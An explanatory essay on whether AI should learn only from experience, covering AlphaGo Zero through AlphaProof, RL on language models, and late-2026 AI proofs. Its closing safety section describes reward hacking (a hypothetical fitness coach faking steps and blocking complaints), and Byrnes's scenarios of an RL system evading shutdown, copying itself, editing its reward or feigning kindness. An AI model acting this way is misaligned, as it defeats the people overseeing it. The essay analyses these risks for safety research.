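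Many RL systems also learn to estimate this expected total for any state they are in. In Go, the only reward comes at the end, and a loss after 200 moves contains very little information about which moves were bad. If the estimate is high until move 80 and drops right after, move 80 was probably a bad one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The AlphaGo that beat Lee first learned to predict millions of moves by human experts, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind left the human games out of the next version, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how this program started with a randomly set neural network and the rules of Go. A few months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a simpler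 and more general version that works in nearly the same way.

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In a position with three legal moves, for example, it might give move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, and estimate the outcome at +0.1, a slight advantage.

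Before it moves, the program runs a tree search, which explores, say, 100 possible continuations of the game. At each step, the search favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches. If the positions after A turn out to be worse than they looked and those after B better, the search explores B more and more often, and might finish with 20 visits to A, 70 to B and 10 to C. The program then chooses its move using these counts as new probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%.

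The same program plays both sides until the game ends. If the player who was to move in this position goes on to win, the outcome is +1. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the real outcome, by reducing this error:

error = (outcome − estimate)² − sum over moves of (search probability × log of network probability)

Here the first part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is 1.18, so the total error is 1.99. If an adjustment moved the network's probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%, and its estimate to +0.2, the error would fall to 0.64 + 1.01 = 1.65. Real adjustments are far smaller, and AlphaZero's training averaged each one over 4,096 positions. The full formula has another term that stops the network's internal numbers from growing too large.

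After the adjustment, the network immediately proposes moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and finds even better moves, which become the next targets. At first, the network's estimates are noise, and the only real information comes from the rules, which determine who won. The network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end of the game, then the earlier positions that lead to them.

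The opponent is the same program, so it improves at the same rate, and the games never become too easy to learn from. Silver and Sutton want all training data to have this property.

### The record from AlphaGo to AlphaProof

AlphaGo Zero needed about three days and five million games to surpass the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and it won their match 100–0. The American Go Association (2017) reported that after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. It rediscovered many sequences that human players knew, and sometimes improved on them.

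Huang and Lin base Sequoia's technical case mainly on this program. They write that removing human pre-training and learning purely by self-play raised its Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 400-point lead means odds of winning of ten to one, and a 1,300-point lead means odds of nearly 1,800 to one.

The numbers are right, but removing human data accounts for only a small part of the difference. AlphaGo Master, which came between the two programs, used essentially the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but still started from human games and kept some handmade features. Master reached 4,858, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. So at least three-quarters of the gain came before human data was removed. Removing it, along with the other remaining changes, added at most about 330 points.

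Another experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper gives Silver's thesis stronger support. The researchers trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human professionals. It was stronger than the self-taught program at first, but was losing to it within a day. It still predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, so it played worse despite being the better imitator, as the thesis predicts.

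AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for games other than Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves, and trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with human expertise built in, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the shogi champion, in less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games.

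In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins and eight losses. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have selected them much better. It also discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, calls it the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong.

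MuZero, which followed in 2019, planned using a learned model of each game instead of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. The game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final score.

Later systems took on harder problems. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players act in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. It learned first from human games, then from a league of programs that trained against one another, and ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. Kahn describes it as able to beat the world's best, which somewhat overstates the team's own claim that it reached grandmaster level.

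AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. It combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's method. Silver and Sutton say that it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into the formal language, and the program spent up to three days on some of them.

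The most recent result concerns the rule by which an RL system updates its policy from experience. Researchers normally design this rule, but in an October 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues used a second neural network to produce it. Many copies of an RL system played Atari games under the rule, and the researchers adjusted the second network so that the copies earned more reward. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat every existing rule on the Atari benchmark, as The Next Web reports, and did well on games not used to discover it. Oh now runs RL at Ineffable, so the company may well want to discover its algorithms the same way.

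| System | Year | Task | Human data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | Millions of expert moves | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | None | Beat that AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi, Go | None | Beat the champion programs |
| MuZero | 2019 | The same, and Atari | None | Matched AlphaZero without using the rules to plan |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II | Human games | Grandmaster level |
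| AlphaProof | 2024 | Formal mathematics | Pre-trained model and about 100,000 proofs | Silver-medal standard |
| DiscoRL | 2025 | Finding a learning rule | None | Best rule on Atari |

### How far the record supports the thesis

Lightspeed presents Silver's career as the steady removal of human input, which is true from AlphaGo to MuZero. But his systems for StarCraft and mathematics used human data again, and those tasks are the most like the ones Ineffable wants to solve. Even Move 37 came from a program first trained on human games. The move is good evidence that a machine can go beyond its human training data, but it doesn't show that the data limited it.

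Go was easier than mathematics to learn from nothing because even random play produces a winner, so every game contains a little information about which moves are better. Random steps in mathematics almost never produce a proof. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 50 choices at each, a random attempt succeeds about once in 10³⁴ tries. A program that never succeeds gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. Human examples make a first success feasible.

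Silver's side has a good reply. The original AlphaGo also seemed to need human games, but nineteen months after it beat Lee, a program trained without them was much stronger. Researchers had used human data as a shortcut because they did not yet have a good enough learning method, and the same may be true of proofs and StarCraft. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one it started with, so most of its experience already came from its own work. That doesn't show it could have managed without the first 100,000 human proofs, which may have made the rest possible.

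Researchers can also help a program reach its first success without human examples by starting it on very easy problems or rewarding it for reaching situations it has not seen before. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a 2025 paper, provides some encouraging evidence from outside Silver's own work. It introduces Dreamer, an RL system that learns a world model and practises inside it. Dreamer learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a long task that requires several tools, without copying human play. But it was rewarded for each of a dozen milestones that people had chosen, so some human knowledge came in through the reward instead of the training data.

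Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" offers a broader argument for Silver's side. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own intuitions into AI systems, and that general methods using a lot of computing power keep beating those systems. AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish fits this pattern very well. It is less clear whether the argument also counts against pre-training on human text, which is itself a general method that improves with more computing power and had been beating more specialised approaches for years.

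Sriramagiri and colleagues at EQT appeal instead to evolution, which had no existing intelligence to imitate but still produced minds that do mathematics on about 20 watts. This shows that intelligence can arise from action and feedback alone, but not that a company has the time and resources to repeat the process, which by EQT's own account took billions of years. Today's scientists also learn from other people for about two decades before they discover anything, which looks much more like pre-training followed by RL than like a superlearner.

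### Ineffable's more radical version

The 2025 essay doesn't require a system to start without human data. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof, which learned partly from human proofs, as an example of the new approach, and they praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for applying RL to a language model. They write that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of independent learning. They add in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns only from experience but much of its experience is of people.

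Ineffable's plan to use no pre-training and no imitation is therefore riskier than the approach in the essay. The best argument for it is probably that a model trained on human data can inherit human mistakes. A model that begins with human concepts may search only near them. For example, learning to imitate human players led AlphaGo to rate Move 37 as a one-in-ten-thousand choice. A system that starts from nothing has no such habits, so it might develop methods that people would never have tried. It would at least show which parts of human knowledge are a matter of habit.

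It is less obvious why such a system would get from motor skills to science. Silver's answer goes back to a 2021 paper he wrote with Sutton and two others. *Reward is enough* proposes that a single reward can produce many kinds of intelligence if the environment is rich enough, because even a simple goal then requires many skills. Different rewards in different environments could account for echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. On this view, Ineffable doesn't have to teach a system language or mathematics if it can build a world in which the system needs them to do well.

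Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as living "in a world built to teach it", and Ineffable and Nvidia refer in their joint announcement to learning "through simulation and experience". They say this kind of experience differs so much from human language that the system may need new types of network as well as new algorithms. Ineffable does not seem to have published any research so far, so outsiders have to rely mostly on these short descriptions.

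In simulation, a system can fail millions of times without risk to anyone, and much faster than in a laboratory. But Silver and Sutton wrote in their essay that the RL systems of the 2010s never progressed from simulations, with their precisely defined rewards, to the open-ended problems of the real world. They proposed connecting AI to the real world. Ineffable apparently intends to build better simulations instead, which may work, but the essay offers little support for that approach.

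In 2026 Sutton started his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from Sequoia, which co-led Silver's round, the two argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its model of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". A superlearner's experience in a simulation differs somewhat from synthetic data because the system's own actions produce it, but their point about simulators applies directly to Ineffable's plan.

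The problem is more serious for some subjects than for others. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulation, it could rediscover the laws the programmers put in, or use them to design an engine nobody had thought of, but it could not find out that those laws were wrong without measurements from the real world.

In mathematics, a proof that passes a formal checker is valid, and running the checker takes very little compute. If the thesis is right, the first strong evidence Ineffable could produce is probably a new theorem from a system that has never seen a human proof.

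## The case that language models can already discover new things

In the autumn of 2026, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had learned from human proofs proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, while Ineffable had yet to publish a result. Anyone defending Silver's thesis now has to explain why the systems that overtook human mathematicians had started by learning from their work.

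Defenders of the opposing view agree with him that a system must try things and learn from the results to go beyond what people know, but they disagree about where it should start. Pre-training gives a model a rough guide to which steps are worth trying, and RL can search from there. People took thousands of years to discover that algebra and calculus are useful, and a system that starts without this knowledge has to rediscover it before it can find anything new. Pre-training may also pass on human habits, but RL can train away bad ones when they reduce reward.

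### Reinforcement learning inside language models

Developers now do much of an LLM's later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a known answer, programs that must pass a set of tests, and proofs in a formal language like Lean. Researchers call this method RL with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the most influential public description of it.

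In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say 16. A checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers more likely and each token in the wrong answers less likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

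If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes succeeds before training begins. Pre-training on human data makes that possible. Both sides use RL, so the dispute with Silver is about whether to start from human data.

### How much a reward can teach

Information theory makes the case for pre-training more precise. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The average amount depends on the chance of passing, p:

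information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is one half, this is one bit. When p is tiny, almost every attempt fails, as expected, so the result carries almost no information.

Text gives a model something to learn at every token. A model that considered 100,000 tokens equally likely to come next would get 16.6 bits from seeing the right one. A trained model gets much less because it already predicts well, but a page of text still gives it hundreds of bits, while a pass-or-fail mark on a page-long answer gives it at most one. Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2016 lecture, where he compared RL to the cherry on a cake that consisted mostly of learning to predict.

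Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each with two options, only one of them right. A system that chooses at random succeeds once in 2³⁰ attempts, or about one in a billion. Even after a billion attempts, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it has never succeeded. Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides, on average, about 0.00000003 bits of information. A person who writes out one correct solution supplies all 30 choices, or 30 bits.

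Pre-training on other people's solutions to similar tasks usually won't supply the exact answer, but suppose it makes the model choose correctly 90% of the time at each of the 30 steps. The chance of getting all 30 right is then 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. Each attempt carries a quarter of a bit of information, more than eight million times as much as before. A group of 16 attempts will include a success about half the time, and RL can use those successes to raise the model's success rate further.

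The argument has limits. Most of the bits in a page of text concern spelling, style or facts irrelevant to the task, while the one bit of reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. The argument also applies only to rare pass-or-fail rewards, not to everything a system can learn from experience. AlphaZero's search gave it a target for every move, and playing an opponent of equal strength kept the result of each game uncertain. A system that learns a world model can learn from everything it observes, so its experience may contain as much information as text.

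The environment can also make the task easier. If the system in the example got a reward after each correct step and could continue from there, it would need about two tries per step, or 60 in all. Ineffable therefore needs environments with such intermediate rewards, or algorithms that work without them. Placing the rewards by hand would reintroduce human knowledge, as it did with Dreamer.

### The Unique Games proof

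On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, it states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof implies that, for many practical problems, no fast method can do much better than the best known approximations.

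OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model and puts the average computing used at roughly that of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. For those, people chose the problem and built the model but didn't guide the search. The Unique Games result may not have been produced this way.

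OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August. By 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), OpenAI had announced its proof about the behaviour of fluids, and experts were hearing rumours of a Unique Games proof. Two weeks is very little time to pre-train a leading model from scratch, so OpenAI more likely trained an existing one further, though that is a guess.

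The best evidence that the proof's method was new comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code, a way of encoding information that tolerates errors, was neither of the two that experts would have expected, and she still thought a proof might exist that used a third, more natural one. She also found the paper horribly written and impossible to read without AI help.

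These were text messages sent on the first night, not a considered review. They still pose a problem for Silver's side, which expects a model that starts from human concepts to search near them, because an expert in those concepts found the result alien. Other results in the release also surprised specialists. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether a suitable classical aid would always let a quantum computer carry out any given operation efficiently. The model proved that it would, though most people in the field expected the opposite. It also found a faster way to multiply large matrices, using a completely different approach from the previous best method.

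### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, puts the tightest possible bounds on the number of primes up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 he had found with Claude, the company's model. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

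The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result. Two of those programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. There is no version for people to read. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

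A person contributed a great deal to this proof. Torres summarises reporting that contrasts the months of expert-guided work behind it with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge writes that he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and that he found the right full-scale counterpart to that setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

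The method is partly old. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who gave a new proof of a similar statement for systems of functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses functions with repeated zeros, which mathematicians detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because they can't be differentiated.

To imitate those repeated zeros, the proof uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising idea of chaining √X of them together when studying the primes up to X. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

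Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he had reasons to be generous to it, but he also had a personal reason to claim more of the credit and could have done so. The proof is good evidence that an LLM can contribute a new and decisive idea, but weaker evidence that one could have chosen the approach alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have required the expertise of the human guiding the model.

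Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The conjecture is that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, has no short formula built from additions and multiplications, even if the formula can reuse intermediate results. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a slightly different bound for each proof, so the arguments probably differ. Either way, more than one company's model could settle such problems.

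### What Silver could reply

Silver could point out that all these successes came where a computer can check the answers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, raised the same objection to ten earlier OpenAI results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he argued that mathematics, unlike cancer research and most real decisions, offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems.

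That is true, but it doesn't help Ineffable much. A superlearner needs a reward too, and Silver's own successes came in games with clear winners and in formal mathematics. If LLMs can discover things because their rewards are checkable, that supports his view that experience is what matters, but it isn't a reason to leave out human data.

His better reply is that the models started from human mathematics and may have gone only as far as it allowed. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said that it had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Anthropic described one of Claude's earlier results on the Riemann zeta function as extending mathematicians' ideas in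 new and surprising ways.

Human mathematicians depend on their predecessors in the same way, and some of the earlier work behind Alpöge's proof did not come from humans. His timeline of the advances leading to the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

Nobody knew how to prove these theorems before LLMs did, so Index Ventures' broad claim that human knowledge is a ceiling on intelligence is now false of LLMs. The proofs don't refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim, which is about imitation alone, because these models probably learned a good deal by reinforcement learning (RL). There could still be a higher ceiling, set by how far RL can get when it starts from human knowledge.

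### Whether RL extends the base model

Researchers usually try to measure that reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model, which has had only pre-training, solves a problem 1% of the time. Over 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success. RL that raised the rate to 80% would make the model far more useful without making it able to solve anything new.

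Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. In one comparison on 30 problems from a hard American maths contest, with 1,024 attempts at each, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved another four, and the RL-trained model alone solved none.

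Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in that contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and in most cases found at least one valid solution. The result seems real, at least for the fairly short RL runs they studied.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for much longer. Training ran for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, with measures to stop the model from settling too early on a few methods. Its single-attempt score rose by about 15 percentage points in maths and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model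 had been weakest. On some maths tests, where the starting model was already good, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

Nvidia sells the chips for long RL runs and later invested in Ineffable, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The model had also learned from a much stronger model's written reasoning before the experiment, so it is a poor stand-in for a base model. But ProRL shows that a short run can't establish what RL can't do.

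A cleaner test requires knowing exactly what the model saw in pre-training, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. RL produced real gains, measured over 128 attempts, when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model. It added little when they were already familiar or far out of reach. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple text operations, then used RL to train it to combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practised.

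These studies suggest that RL can extend a model's abilities in steps by combining skills it already has, but can't easily teach it a skill that doesn't build on them. That explains the autumn's proofs rather well, since many such steps can take a model far from where it started. It is also a problem for Silver, because a system with no pre-training has no skills to combine at first.

The finding of Yue and colleagues also supports Silver less than it seems to. If RL only makes a base model's rare successes more frequent, then a model pre-trained mostly on human text could already have produced the Unique Games proof, given enough attempts. Human data would still set a ceiling, but one far above anything people had managed to do. However, most of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones that produced the proofs, and larger models may behave differently.

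### Learning without human examples after pre-training

Two other experiments used human help only in pre-training. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format. On the 2024 edition of the same American contest, this training raised the share of problems the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved on a single attempt from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write longer reasoning and to check its own work. It also mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to follow, and DeepSeek went back to using some worked examples for its main release.

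R1-Zero still trained on problems and answers that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed those too in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. The model might have to work out what a short program outputs for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

The model also earns a reward for inventing puzzles of the right difficulty. If it solves a puzzle in 20% of its attempts, the reward for inventing it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it solves the puzzle in 90% of its attempts, the reward is only 0.1. It gets no reward for inventing puzzles that it always or never solves. This keeps the practice hard but possible, as playing an equally strong opponent did for AlphaZero.

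A seven-billion-parameter model, already pre-trained on code, improved its average score on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on maths tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its additional training was only on code. It slightly outperformed earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems.

Silver could fairly claim this as support, since a system that sets its own problems is close to what he wants. But the gains grew with the strength of the starting model. The average score across all tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Self-play seems to have amplified what the models gained from pre-training, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have replaced pre-training.

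### What would favour each side

The most useful experiment would compare a system pre-trained on human text with one that started from nothing, giving both the same computing power, formal language and proof checker. The pre-trained system would almost certainly lead at first. If Silver is right, the system that started from nothing would eventually overtake it, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games. If the gap stayed the same or grew, that would be strong evidence for pre-training, though Silver's side could always say that the experiment had stopped too soon.

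The idea that human data limits what LLMs can discover will look more plausible if their discoveries become rarer once they have tried the obvious combinations of known methods, and less plausible if longer RL runs keep producing proofs that the base model couldn't find in any feasible number of attempts. Important discoveries in subjects without an automatic checker would strengthen the case for LLMs much more than another theorem would.

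Silver and Sutton's example of an AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago suggests a further test. Researchers could pre-train a model only on text from before 1905, give it the measurements physicists had at the time and let it propose experiments. If it arrived at relativity, human data would be a good starting point even when part of it is wrong. If it kept explaining its results with the ether, the invisible medium that most physicists then believed carried light, and a system trained without the old text did better, Silver would have the evidence his thesis now lacks.

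## Whether a system trained only on rewards can be kept safe

If Silver is right, a system that learns without human data will eventually know things no person knows, and people will have to control it without fully understanding what it is doing. Silver accepts this could be dangerous. He has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and his essay with Sutton discusses several risks of their approach. Neither he nor Ineffable seems to have published a detailed plan for dealing with them.

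### What Silver and his investors say

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. A system that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in than a chatbot that waits for each question. They also expect it to be harder to interpret if it stops thinking in human ways.

But they also list three possible benefits. One is that a system that keeps learning might notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, which a fixed system can't do.

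Developers could also correct a bad reward over time. In Silver and Sutton's design, users' feedback keeps adjusting the network that sets the reward. The essay uses the example of a machine that makes paperclips until it has consumed all of the Earth's resources. Under their design, signs of human concern would change the machine's goal long before that point. They admit that this doesn't guarantee that the system's goals would exactly match people's.

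The last benefit is that real experiments take time. A drug designed with AI would still need trials, and such delays "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

Ineffable's plan weakens all three. A simulation can run as fast as the company's chips allow, so the brake mostly disappears. Kahn also takes Junhyuk Oh's hiring as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research. The other two benefits depend on people being there to react. Ineffable could add human feedback later, or treat it as part of the system's experience, but it has not said whether it will do either.

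Simulation has a safety advantage because it lets developers watch how agents treat one another before anything they do affects a real person. Silver told Wired in April that the agents in Ineffable's simulations would collaborate, according to GeekWire.

The investors mostly vouch for Silver's character. Lightspeed writes that powerful systems belong with people who take their possible effects seriously, and that Silver has thought carefully about this throughout his career. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" and was impressed by his answers, but doesn't say what they were. Sequoia's announcement doesn't discuss safety at all. Silver may well deserve the praise, but he still has to find a reward that is safe to maximise.

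### How a high score can hide a bad result

A reward is a proxy for the designer's goal, and a system can increase its reward without achieving that goal. For instance, a program trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course.

The example of an AI fitness coach shows why this gets worse as systems become more capable. It is adapted from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a company rewards the coach with one point for every thousand steps that a user's wristband records. At first the coach can only send messages. Its encouragement gets the user from 3,000 steps a day to 8,000, so its daily score rises from 3 to 8, and both the user and the company are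 happy.

Then the company lets the coach control household devices and hire people online. The coach can now have someone attach the wristband to a paint shaker, where it would record two steps a second, or 172,800 a day.

The company notices and starts deducting 200 points whenever the user complains. Honest coaching scores best again until the coach can block complaints.

| What the coach does | Real steps | Recorded steps | Original score | Score with complaint penalty |
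|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Uses the paint shaker | 3,000 | 172,800 | 172.8 | −27.2 |
| Uses the shaker and blocks complaints | 3,000 | 172,800 | 172.8 | 172.8 |

Both rewards worked well when the coach had few options, but each new ability gave it ways to score that the company had not considered. A superlearner is supposed to be very good at finding what people have missed. The Next Web raised this problem on the day of the announcement, asking what would stop Ineffable's system from pursuing an unexpected proxy.

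Silver has discussed this problem on DeepMind's podcast. His interviewer pointed out that a system told to minimise someone's resting heart rate could reduce it to zero. Silver replied that people could say when they started to feel uncomfortable, and the system would then adjust its mix of goals. He said the subject needed an enormous amount of research and that he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers".

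Human feedback has worked well for weaker systems. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes how people with no technical training taught an RL system complex goals, sometimes with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. Nobody had to define the goal in advance, which DeepMind considered important because getting a goal even slightly wrong could be dangerous.

### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes agrees with Silver that the most powerful future AI will probably learn by RL and have little in common with today's language models. He has worked for years on making such systems safe, and he says neither he nor anyone else has a good plan for doing so.

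Byrnes's main objection is that human feedback is just another measurement. A system that is rewarded when people seem happy can get more reward by forcing them to give good ratings, or by changing the people. Silver and Sutton's second network would choose among many signals, perhaps a hundred, but Byrnes argues that this doesn't help if maximising any combination of them is dangerous.

Developers deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train a system, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for quite a while and produce impressive, profitable systems. It fails once a system can plan well enough to foresee being switched off, because the system can then plan to avoid it. Such a system might behave well until no one could stop it.

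He describes a second failure that could occur even with a perfect reward. Like AlphaGo Zero, the system learns to estimate how much reward each option will bring and uses the estimate to plan. The estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the reward corrects it only after the system has acted. That is too late if the system's mistake was to copy itself onto other computers.

Byrnes's best example of this gap between reward and motivation is that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking the drugs. Some addicts even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but if a machine did the same, a developer who relied on the reward to control it would have lost that control.

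In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, Byrnes adds that programmers have to write RL rewards in code, not in ordinary language. A developer could get around this by having a language model judge whether the coach had really helped its user. But for Ineffable, that would reintroduce human data through the reward.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and other researchers debated the critique in the comments. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve most reward cheating anyway to build a very capable system. This is probably the most encouraging answer for Ineffable, because a superlearner that gets its points from a bug in the simulator will never discover anything, which gives the company a commercial reason to prevent such cheating. Another reader replied that developers might fix the problem in every case they test and still see it return in more extreme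 ones. That seems right, because a company under commercial pressure mainly fixes the failures that spoil its results. A system that did excellent science but resisted being switched off could look like a success for a long time.

A different reader doubted that RL necessarily makes a system pursue reward single-mindedly. It might instead produce habits and aversions, as it seems to in people. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that only gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes answered that the danger is the same whether a system is thinking about its reward or is callous by habit. He attributes much of people's decency to inborn social drives, such as wanting to be liked, which nobody yet knows how to put into code.

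Silver and Sutton have not specified a reward that would be safe for a very capable system to maximise, and Byrnes is right to ask them for one. He is less convincing when he says that a system trained only on rewards is almost certainly pretending if it seems kind. That depends on how training shapes the system's motives, and nobody has built a system like this yet.

### What disappears with the human text

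An LLM usually writes out some of its reasoning in words, so developers can look there for signs of cheating. This method is imperfect, and RL can make it less effective, as when DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to mix languages. A superlearner would start with no human words. If it developed its own language, people would have to decipher it without any existing translations.

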